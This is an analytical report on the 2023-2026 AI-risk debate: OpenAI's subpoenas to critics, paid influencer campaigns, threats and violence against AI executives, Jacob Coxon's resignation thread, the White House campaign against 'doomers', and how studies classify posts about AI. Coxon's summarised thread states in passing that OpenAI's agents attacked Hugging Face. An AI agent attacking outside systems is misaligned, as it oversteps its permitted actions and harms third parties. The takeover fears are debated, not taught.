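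The three disputes are therefore limited evidence about the ARCHES warning, which concerned existential risk. The Pentagon dispute was about surveillance and weapons, and most state laws covered more ordinary harms. Only Sacks's quarrel with Clark began with the fear that AI might escape human control. The officials' language on that subject became partisan before politicians had divided over it by party. Hegseth used "effective altruism" as an insult in a contract dispute, and Trump described Anthropic as part of the radical left months before he called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

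Critch and Krueger had also worried that politics might make researchers less candid. In the case before Judge Lin, 38 employees of AI companies told the court that the penalties would "chill" professional debate about catastrophic misuse. These employees supported Anthropic and were making a prediction, and nobody has measured whether researchers have since said less. Anthropic kept issuing warnings, but it could afford to sue over the penalties.

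## 2023 to 2026: threats, legal demands and paid posts

People on every side of the AI debate have accused their opponents of harassment. They use the word for at least four different things, some much more serious than others.

| Type | How to recognise it | Evidence it needs | A case from the AI debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh criticism | Someone attacks a claim, a decision or a person's competence, perhaps rudely | The post and whatever it was answering | Thomas Bloom calling OpenAI's claim about the Erdős problems "a dramatic misrepresentation" |
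| Spontaneous pile-on | Many people attack one person within hours or days, without a plan | The times of the posts and what set them off | The anger at Sam Bowman's post about Claude reporting its users |
| Targeted abuse or threats | Slurs, threats or repeated unwanted contact | The messages themselves and, for crimes, police or court records | The abuse of Timnit Gebru |
| Coordinated campaign | Someone plans, pays for or directs the posts | Payment records, a shared brief, or proof that the same people control the accounts | Paid videos about China and AI in 2026 |

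Users of X can see the timing and wording of posts, but neither proves much about whether the posts were coordinated. Hundreds of people may criticise a post in the same hour because they have all just read it. Identical sentences are better evidence of coordination, though people also copy slogans they like. Payment records rarely become public unless somebody leaks them, and usually only the platform can tell whether one person runs twenty accounts. A coordinated campaign can also be polite, as when OpenAI staff posted the same sentence in support of Sam Altman.

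### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, as part of its defence against Elon Musk's lawsuit over its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of the four types.

OpenAI had some reason to suspect that Musk was working through others. It called his $97.4 billion offer for the company in February a "sham bid" meant to disrupt its fundraising. Fortune (2025) reported that a court filing in August revealed he had sought Mark Zuckerberg's help with the offer. In an April filing, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of "malicious campaigns" aimed at his more than 200 million followers on X. That was one party's allegation in a lawsuit, and Musk's posts alone would not show that he was directing his followers.

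In August, a sheriff's deputy brought Nathan Calvin a subpoena from OpenAI while he was at dinner with his wife. Calvin was the general counsel of Encode, which had three full-time employees and had worked on SB 53, California's AI safety law. On 10 October, after the governor had signed the law, he described the visit in a thread on X, which thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI #15*. Calvin wrote that OpenAI might have been acting in good faith if it had asked only about Encode's funders and contacts with Musk, but that it had also asked for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He believed that OpenAI was using its lawsuit with Musk as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

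Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on X the same day. He wrote that Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had not fully disclosed its funding, which "raises legitimate questions about what is going on". He called subpoenas a normal way to gather information in a lawsuit. According to The Decoder, he added that sending a deputy was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but only offered comments to align it with other standards.

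Kwon's answer explains why OpenAI asked about Musk better than it explains why OpenAI requested everything Encode had written about SB 53. If Musk had secretly paid for Encode's lobbying, those documents might have been relevant to the case, but OpenAI could have asked about the money first. Calvin said Encode received none from Musk. OpenAI was also less neutral on the law than Kwon made it sound. While legislators were still negotiating SB 53, it asked the governor to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's code of practice. In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), Calvin said this proposal could have exempted OpenAI from key requirements.

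Other recipients described similar demands. Tyler Johnston, the only employee of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, wrote on X that he would have answered a question about Musk's funding with "a simple 'man I wish'". His group had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year. OpenAI asked for information about all its donors and for all its communications about the company's governance, including confidential conversations with former employees. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, also says that OpenAI reportedly asked one group for its documents on SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. Musk had publicly supported that bill, which makes the request slightly easier to justify, but so had many people with no connection to him.

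Some of the suspected links were weak. According to The Decoder, OpenAI saw a possible connection to Musk because the chair of one group lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, but the homeowners were an elderly couple. The Future of Life Institute was a more reasonable target, because Musk had given it $10 million in 2015.

The court record partly supports the critics. In August a judge who had allowed OpenAI to investigate Musk's takeover bid said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" (evidence-gathering) that OpenAI was attempting. Calvin was probably referring to this when he wrote that a magistrate judge had "chastised" OpenAI, but he acknowledged that the criticism concerned its broader conduct in the case, not the subpoena he received. Encode refused to hand over any documents, and by 10 October OpenAI had not responded. In American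 courts, a party whose subpoena is refused normally has to ask a judge to enforce it, so Calvin's claim that OpenAI had "no legal right" to the material had not been tested.

OpenAI sent every subpoena, so common control is not in question, but its motive is disputed. The breadth of the demands is evidence of that motive but doesn't prove it. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that recipients would face large bills whether they complied or fought. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer refused, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Grimmelmann compared the subpoenas to Musk's own lawsuits against non-profits that had criticised X.

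Some of the sharpest criticism on X came from people who knew OpenAI well. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. Helen Toner, a former board member, praised some of the company's work but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work. Both posted under their own names and gave reasons, which made their posts criticism rather than abuse. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, which had also received a subpoena, worried that the argument was drawing attention away from OpenAI's restructuring, which most of the groups had criticised.

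### Influencers paid by both sides

The clearest evidence of a coordinated campaign is on the industry's side. Leading the Future, the industry-funded political group, planned to support friendly candidates from both parties and pay for digital advertisements, according to Fortune (2025). Its offshoot Build American AI promotes the industry's preferred policies, especially replacing state rules with federal ones. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the offshoot was preparing a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign.

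In spring 2026 WIRED reported that a marketing agency, SM4, was offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video on behalf of Build American AI. Tech Oversight (2026), a campaign group critical of the industry, published excerpts from the report. An SM4 employee said the client wanted videos to explain "why beating China is so important". One sample script presented the paid message as a personal discovery: "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US".

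The newsletter itbb reports in *The Influence Machine* that the agency chose creators with left-of-centre audiences, many of them women who post about family life, and that the funding was not disclosed. It also reports that Leading the Future had raised or received commitments for more than $140 million in total. One percent of that would pay for 280 videos at $5,000 each. The campaign was coordinated, with a client, an agency, a price and a script, but it was meant to persuade viewers, and the sample messages did not attack any critic of AI.

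AI safety groups pay creators too. ControlAI, a British non-profit, received just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the series SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. One video of this kind was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

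Smaller projects raise money on Manifund, a website where donors fund proposals in public. According to its description on Manifund, one project had recruited ten creators, who had posted more than 15 videos and drawn over a million views. Its examples included a video about how little GPT supposedly valued Donald Trump's life. The maker of an AI safety TikTok channel had earlier raised $143,000 for a documentary about SB 1047, including $20,000 from the Future of Life Institute, according to his Manifund page. The institute also runs a funding programme for creators, the Digital Media Accelerator.

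The safety groups have been more open about their payments. ControlAI talked to journalists about its deals, and anyone can read the proposals on Manifund. But TikTok viewers will not look up a grant page, so they know who paid only if the video includes a disclosure. American rules on labelling paid endorsements mainly cover products, which makes it easier to leave political messages unlabelled.

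Both sides bought videos on TikTok, Instagram or YouTube, where they could reach people who do not follow the AI debate. These deals are a poor guide to how much of the argument on X is paid for. Users there often call opponents shills, but a donor's interest in a subject is not evidence that the donor paid for a particular post.

### Threats and violence against AI companies

Federal prosecutors allege that on 10 April 2026 Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair, and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police found him with kerosene and a document entitled "Your Last Warning". According to prosecutors, it called for killing AI company chiefs and investors and listed names and addresses (U.S. Attorney's Office,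 Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). The document also discussed "our impending extinction", according to the complaint (quoted in OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026).

Moreno-Gama faces federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm, and state charges that include attempted murder, to which he has pleaded not guilty. At a hearing in July, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. They thought she might have helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb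 Attack*, 2026), but the call is weak evidence of a shared plan.

Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two people on suspicion of firing shots from a car outside Altman's home, but released them without charge. The arrests do not show that the shooting was related to AI.

San Francisco police have responded to several threats against Anthropic and OpenAI employees, according to records described in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, a Wall Street Journal report (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026). On 15 April a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee and told a guard that one of the company's top executives was "going to be killed". He said he needed to warn someone, and the incident ended without violence or an arrest. That month another man, who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name, allegedly threatened online to skin employees'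 children as punishment for a supposed theft. His grievance does not appear to have been about AI causing human extinction.

Police records probably cover threats to executives more completely than threats to their critics. Large companies have guards who log incidents and call the police, while a graduate student who receives threats after an argument on X may just block the sender.

### Are warnings of extinction partly to blame?

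The charges against Moreno-Gama give people who blame "doomers" for violence a serious argument. Someone who believes a handful of named executives are about to kill everyone could see violence against them as self-defence. If the prosecutors' account is right, Moreno-Gama reasoned roughly this way in "Your Last Warning". Critics of AI safety advocates had feared something similar since March 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

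But Yudkowsky was describing how states might enforce an international agreement, which is different from attacking someone's home. Someone who thinks the danger is real can also see that killing one executive would not stop every other company from building AI. The people who signed the 2023 pause letter asked companies and governments to act. A single case, in which the defendant's lawyer describes him as psychotic, cannot show how such warnings affect people in general.

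The warnings also came from the companies, and Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction. According to Ellis and colleagues, executives have been reconsidering both their security and how they talk about their products. Accelerationists have also used language that could inspire violence. Marc Andreessen's manifesto likened delaying AI to murder, and a reader who took that literally might regard regulators as murderers.

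A forecast that AI could kill everyone may be worth publishing even if it frightens some readers, because people cannot prepare for a danger they have not been told about. Calling a named person a murderer adds little to the forecast and gives an unstable reader a target. Publishing that person's home address goes further because it helps an attacker find them, and it does not belong in an argument about risk.

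### Who stops speaking

Some researchers have left the debate on X after pile-ons, though not always permanently. Yann LeCun announced in 2020 that he was quitting Twitter, but he had returned by 2023, when he argued with Max Tegmark about extinction risk. Many academics have moved to Bluesky, but politics and changes to X may have mattered more to them than abuse.

These cases cannot show how common abuse of AI researchers is, but a survey of other scientists gives some idea of the abuse that can follow public argument. In 2021 the journal Nature surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about Covid-19. Fifteen percent had received death threats, and 22 percent had received threats of physical or sexual violence. Those who were attacked most often were the most likely to say that it had greatly affected their willingness to give interviews. The sample was not random, and scientists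 with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. Covid researchers were also discussing lockdowns and vaccines, which affected nearly everyone's life, so the rates for AI researchers may well be lower.

The best comparison for women is Amnesty International's *Troll Patrol* project, which examined tweets sent in 2017 to 778 female politicians and journalists in Britain and the United States. It classed 7.1 percent of the tweets mentioning them as abusive or "problematic", and Black women were 84 percent more likely than white women to be mentioned in such tweets. Gebru's experience fits that pattern, but Amnesty did not study researchers.

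Legal pressure can also keep people quiet. Calvin called the subpoena the "most stressful period of my professional life", though he later published the thread. Johnston thought being uninsurable was "another way of constraining speech", since a group without insurance has more to lose from its next report. People who decide never to post are the hardest to count. Recruiting AI researchers through X would miss many of them, so a survey would have to start from a list of conference authors or company staff and ask what they had chosen not to say.

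## September to December 2026: a resignation thread and the campaign against AI safety advocates

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Less than a week later, President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

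### Coxon's argument

The thread had seven posts. After the announcement, the argument went roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will soon be superhuman, able to hack anything and to acquire real power and resources.
2. The people building them sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Executives tone this down for the press, but admit in private that they are afraid.
3. Many people at OpenAI have not taken in what is at stake. People at Anthropic have, but they think nobody else will act responsibly, so they are racing to get there first.
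4. That is a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". Hurrying to solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people want, would make sense only if there were clearly no better course.
5. American companies might agree to slow down, especially since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Preventing a global race may take something more costly, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

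He ended by asking researchers at the companies whether they would keep their heads down or "call for different conditions".

Safety advocates had been making most of these points for years. Coxon added testimony about what people inside the companies believe and say to each other. Outsiders could not check this testimony, so its credibility depended largely on whether his former colleagues would contradict him.

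### His colleagues agree

They mostly backed him up. By the next morning Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had posted, "Jacob is correct here." In the rest of the post, quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

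The figure is a personal estimate, not an experimental result. It covers the ten years to 2036, whereas Coxon was writing about the end of the 2020s. The two periods are easy to confuse. For example, in *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) quoted Hubinger correctly but shortened the estimate in the summary to "over 10% this decade".

Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time called for "extreme caution". Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards, and OpenAI declined to comment.

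These replies are good evidence that serious fear is common among Anthropic's safety staff, but they do not confirm everything in the thread. In the replies these articles quote, nobody describes an executive expressing fear in private, and Pachocki does not address the claim that many people at OpenAI fail to grasp the danger.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress, and the next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." As paddo points out, they agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban might be necessary, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic would set its own pace while outside evaluators watched, but Coxon had objected to a private company making that decision.

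In paddo's view, Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That was fair in September but is less fair now. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The delay is much smaller than the ban Coxon had in mind, and Anthropic still chose it alone.

### What 173 million views means

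Other researchers had resigned publicly over safety before Coxon. In May 2024 Jan Leike left OpenAI and wrote in a thread that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The thread drew 6.1 million views, and Leike joined Anthropic later that month. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team and warned that "the world is in peril". His warning reached about a million views in 48 hours. Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, about 28 times as many as Leike's thread.

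These numbers are counts of views, not people, although Lichtenberg writes at one point of "over 100 million accounts on X". Nobody outside X knows how many people saw the post. The count also covers only the first post, so it doesn't show how many people went on to read the sixth, where Coxon said he was optimistic that companies could coordinate.

Viewing a post also doesn't imply agreeing with it. On 13 September Coxon's post had 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts, or one like for every 214 views and one repost for about every 1,030. Sharma's warning had about 5,000 reposts for its million views, or one for every 200, so people reposted it about five times as often per view. A likely reason is that Sharma's post circulated mainly among people who already cared about AI safety, while Coxon's reached many who had never thought about it.

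X also changed its ranking system between Leike's thread and the 2026 one, so some of the difference between them could come from that change rather than from public interest. Most of the 2026 thread's views came by 13 September, and the total rose by only about 4 million, to 173 million, by 25 September.

This warning spread when earlier ones had not. paddo credits the replies, since a resignation is one person's claim until senior colleagues confirm it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called the episode a preference cascade, in which people say openly what they already believed because others have started to. The term describes the company staff quite well.

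It fits the wider public less well, since most people had no settled belief to reveal. For them, Lichtenberg suggests an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. This process can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him over Leike or Sharma.

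Lichtenberg also thinks the public was ready for bad news about AI. Opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 64 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building them rapidly was a good thing. But 77 percent were worried about electricity rates, so opposition to data centres did not necessarily reflect fear of extinction. Resentment of the industry may have made people more willing to listen to someone attacking it.

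Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the attempt to stop states from regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to pause AI development, though he had started on it before the thread. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

### Doubts about Coxon

Conservative sites soon questioned the story. On 10 September, Bolt (2026) wrote in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* that the story had become "a lot more complicated".

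One complaint was about Coxon's experience. His "three years" at "both OpenAI and Anthropic" was accurate, but a reader could easily assume that he had spent much of that time at Anthropic. According to a Daily Caller report that paddo cites, he joined Anthropic in July 2026, so he was there for ten weeks at most. Critics said six weeks, and the blog's heading says four months, which does not fit a July start. He had also worked on pretraining rather than alignment, so he was better placed to judge how fast models were improving than whether anyone could control them.

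Coxon based his account of Anthropic on a short stay there and his account of OpenAI on nearly three years of work. Yet the colleagues who confirmed what he said were at Anthropic. Hubinger's reply does not depend on how long Coxon had worked there.

Critics also suspected his motives. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reports that he left two months before his stock options would have vested. That counts against a financial motive but does not rule out a wish for attention or political influence. He plainly wanted influence, since the thread ended with an appeal to other researchers.

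Eighteen minutes before the thread appeared, The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon. Three accounts that post about AI policy quoted the thread within 15 minutes. paddo attributes the Journal's timing to a press embargo, in which a journalist gets a story early and agrees when to publish. This is ordinary practice, and it shows that Coxon planned his announcement. The quick quote posts could mean that friends knew in advance, or that people who follow AI all day saw the thread at once.

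David Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast went much further, suggesting, according to Basu, that the wave of warnings was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) tied to the coming elections and to competition from open models. They were applying Sacks's existing theory of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" to that week's warnings. The theory doesn't easily explain why Anthropic's staff would join in, since the company was preparing for its first public share sale and its own alignment lead had just told prospective investors that it had no plan for its most serious problem.

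On 24 September the critics got better evidence when Pirate Wires, the publication that had defended Beff Jezos in 2023, posted on X that a public relations firm named DEY. had been booking Coxon's interviews. The post, which the user SmokingJoe (2026) copied to the conservative forum Free Republic, said that DEY. represented many prominent AI safety advocates and that Coxon had insisted he was not working with any outside organisation. One source said the firm had also booked interviews for the safety advocate Nate Soares, timed to overlap with Coxon's announcement.

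The next day RedState covered the story in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026). "Receipts" is slang for proof, but Pirate Wires' post cited unnamed sources. If the sources were right, Coxon misled people about the help he had, which is a fair reason to trust him less on other matters that only he can vouch for. The booking of Soares would also mean that at least one firm knew about the resignation in advance. This doesn't show that the firm wrote the thread or talked him into resigning, and it has no bearing on what Hubinger, Marks and Benton believe.

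### The "hoax" posts and the memes

On Monday 14 September Trump published six posts about AI on Truth Social. In one he wrote "I am the Hoax Buster" and called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world "even wilder than the RUSSIA, RUSSIA, RUSSIA HOAX". In another he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". AFP (2026) reported in *'I am the hoax buster'* that he also called opponents of AI and data centres "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel".

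Trump gave no reasons for thinking that AI could not escape control, but he made two arguments about policy. He said that slowing down would hand the lead to China. Many people who worry about AI share that fear, and it is why Coxon wanted to prevent a global race. Trump also asked why AI companies would request regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". It is a good question, but its premise contradicts his adviser Sacks, who had said in 2025 that Anthropic wanted regulation because it would profit from it. If the rules would ruin the company, its warnings look more sincere.

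The same day, Trump called Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was being interviewed on stage at the *All-In* podcast's conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speaker, and Trump told several thousand technology executives and investors that "the robots will not be taking over".

The Pentagon's technology office took up the message on X, posting "Americanism, not effective altruism", which the White House reposted. Scribner reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". In *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, published by Semafor on 17 September, Gold (2026) described how the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

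There is little doubt that the posts were coordinated, since they came from official accounts and the White House repeated what the Pentagon posted. A government may campaign for its policies, and readers could see whose opinion these posts expressed. But their argument was weak. Coxon's thread does not mention effective altruism, and a person can reject that movement entirely and still want to know whether a model will obey its operators.

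The effective altruism movement was still easy to attack. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cite a 2024 survey in which 70 percent of the movement's members leaned left, 75 percent were white and the average age was 32. Some members have argued for open borders. Nolan and Forlini see the attacks as a way to discredit wider public anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation.

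In 2017 Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's largest funder, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million. Effective altruists helped fund both the AI race and the warnings about it, and Émile Torres and other critics on the left have long criticized them for this.

### A memo and an "AI Force"

The following weekend Trump called for an "AI Force" to fight "doomers". Officials and executives began competing to run it, according to *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* (Curi, 2026). By 4 October it had become the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent would also be members.

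Meanwhile, a memo about effective altruism was circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, say it was written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. The memo says the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". (Some effective altruists take the suffering of shrimp seriously.) It lists abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but doesn't tie any of them to Amodei. It also mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor until his conviction for fraud.

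The memo names Amodei among the people who built the movement's network and calls his family's connections "the Anthropic knot". Some of those connections are real, including his sister Daniela's marriage to Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy. But the movement began in 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Amodei denies belonging to the movement, though Anthropic has its own reasons to distance itself from it.

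Like Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk had called for a slowdown that month, but Curi and Caputo report nothing in the memo about them. Trump's allies had personal as well as political reasons for targeting Amodei. Some months earlier, when Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting with the president, officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for him, one of them told Curi and Caputo.

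A written brief is the sort of evidence that distinguishes a coordinated campaign from a pile-on. But this one cannot have started the attacks on effective altruism, which were already well under way when it began circulating in the week of 21 September.

### Who was behind the backlash?

On 25 September the newsletter Model Republic published the most detailed attempt to answer that question, Johnston (2026), *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* Tyler Johnston is not a neutral observer, because he runs the Midas Project, the watchdog group that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025.

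Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts promoting the case against AI safety advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tied AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticised the evaluation group METR or argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. He then counted how often each line of attack appeared each day.

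All nine spiked just after Coxon's resignation, although versions of each had been around for a long time. The attacks on METR probably had more to do with Amodei's essay, which had proposed letting outside evaluators in.

Johnston found that much of the posting came from accounts with ties to the industry or the White House. They included Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, two industry-backed political groups; Alliance for the Future, which opposes regulation and does not disclose its donors; the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which helps fund some of this work; and the *All-In* podcast. But some of the busiest critics had no known ties to the industry, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". A few critics were on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who dismisses fears about safety as industry hype.

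This is useful evidence that organisations with money at stake joined in early and posted a lot. Johnston also claims that industry insiders and political groups were driving the backlash "to a large extent", but his method cannot establish that, because he chose accounts because they had pushed it. Suppose 40 accounts with industry ties each post 50 attacks, and 960 accounts without ties each post five. The first group has written 2,000 of the 6,800 attacks, or 29 percent. A researcher who studies only accounts with more than 20 attacks will find all of the first group and none of the second, and will conclude that accounts with industry ties wrote all the attacks.

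The spikes also have an innocent explanation, which is that many people were talking about AI that week. If posts about AI of every kind rose tenfold, a tenfold rise in attacks on safety advocates would leave the attacks' share of the conversation unchanged. Johnston's charts show how often each line of attack appeared, but not its share. After a post with more than 100 million views, one would also expect many people to start at the same moment, whether or not anyone had told them to. The same goes for the three policy accounts that quoted Coxon within 15 minutes.

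A stronger study would sample all posts about Coxon or effective altruism in those weeks, including friendly ones, and then record who wrote the hostile ones and how many views each got. To show that someone directed the hostile posts, a researcher would need evidence of instructions or payments from before the spike. The industry's groups do pay influencers for messages, as WIRED reported in the spring, but those payments were for TikTok videos about China.

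The critics argue that AI safety groups are the ones running a paid campaign. Johnston partly agrees, writing that many well-funded groups are trying hard to put their message about AI risk before the public and that "any powerful interest group deserves skepticism". If Pirate Wires is right about DEY., professional publicists were working on Coxon's side within hours. Critics also claimed to have traced money from safety donors to fellowships for advocates. These claims seemed weak to paddo, but nobody had answered them by 13 September.

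Johnston replies that the accusation "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". That seems about right as far as money goes, but it leaves him in an awkward position. He treats the industry's spending as a reason to distrust its arguments, and would not want readers to treat his own side's spending that way. Both sides' claims about risk and regulation still have to be judged on their merits.

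### Did the public pay more attention?

Polls suggest it did. Johnston cites Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, which found that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week of September than in the whole previous year. This measure, which pollsters call salience, shows how much people care about a subject, not which side they take, so both Coxon and Trump could have contributed to the rise.

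Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. They add that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign, but a single poll cannot show growth without earlier results for the same question. The poll does suggest that the "hoax" posts had not persuaded most people, although it is unknown whether the number would have been higher without them.

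X deserves only part of the credit. In the six days after Coxon's thread, the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, share prices fell, and the president attacked the idea on Truth Social and over a loudspeaker in Los Angeles. Newspapers and television covered all of this for weeks. Many of the people Blue Rose polled had probably heard of Coxon without opening X.

### October to December

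On 29 September, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". On 8 October, he wrote on Truth Social that the White House considered anyone who used the old term "THE ENEMY", but did not say what would happen to them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence' is 'the enemy'*, notes that the order binds only federal agencies. Even there, the change was incomplete. The Justice Department told its staff to use the new term in court filings "when appropriate", and Axios found the old one still on some government pages.

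Some of the objections came from the right. In *Trump Declares AI Holdouts "THE ENEMY" As Washington Targets Tech Critics*, published in the conservative magazine The New American, Kyrylenko (2026) argued that technological ambitions do not override constitutional rights.

The new name could confuse the argument about risk. Since Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, people in this debate have used "superintelligence" to mean a mind far beyond any human's, which does not exist yet. Coxon used the word in that sense. If officials use it for every chatbot, warnings about superintelligence will sound like complaints about products already on sale, and reassurances about those products will seem to answer the warnings. Researchers who search for posts by keyword will also have to allow for the change.

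By November Trump's stated position on guardrails had shifted. After meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" for AI were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, published in December.

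## What studies of posts about AI have measured, and how far X reflects the public

Most claims about the mood of the AI debate on X come from people describing their own feeds. A few research teams have collected posts about AI in bulk and counted what was in them. Their results depend heavily on how they chose the posts and what they set their software to look for.

### How researchers study posts

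Most teams find posts by searching for keywords. Zhang, in *Twitter dreams of AI*, gathered about 900,000 tweets from 2021 that contained "artificial intelligence", which leaves out people who wrote only "AI". Some relevant posts contain neither term. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, mention that city employees did not think of automated licence plate readers as AI, and people who complain about these cameras online may not call them AI either. Keyword searches may therefore miss some of the present harms that AI ethics researchers study. Researchers can instead start by choosing whose posts to study. Lewis, Markowitz and Bunquin (2025), in *Journalists, Emotions, and the Introduction of Generative AI Chatbots*, analysed nearly a million tweets by journalists at major US news outlets from before and after ChatGPT's launch.

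Researchers then classify the posts by sentiment or stance, usually with software because there are too many to read. Sentiment is how positive or negative the wording is, and stance is the author's position on a particular question. The three posts below are invented.

| Post | Sentiment | Would the author support a pause in AI training? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm terrified of what these companies are building. Stop now." | Negative | Yes |
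| "The doomers are a miserable cult and I'm sick of them." | Negative | No |
| "Wonderful news! They've agreed to delay the next model." | Positive | Yes |

A sentiment score groups the first two authors together, although they are opponents, and separates the first and third authors, although they agree. If safety advocates celebrated a new law while accelerationists angrily opposed it, average sentiment might not change.

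Measuring stance requires a clear question. The labelling guide in *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), a study of prompts written for chatbots, defines the pro-AI side as people who think both that AI is beneficial and that current policy is adequate. Someone who loves the technology and wants it regulated fits neither side, and many people at AI companies say they hold roughly that view.

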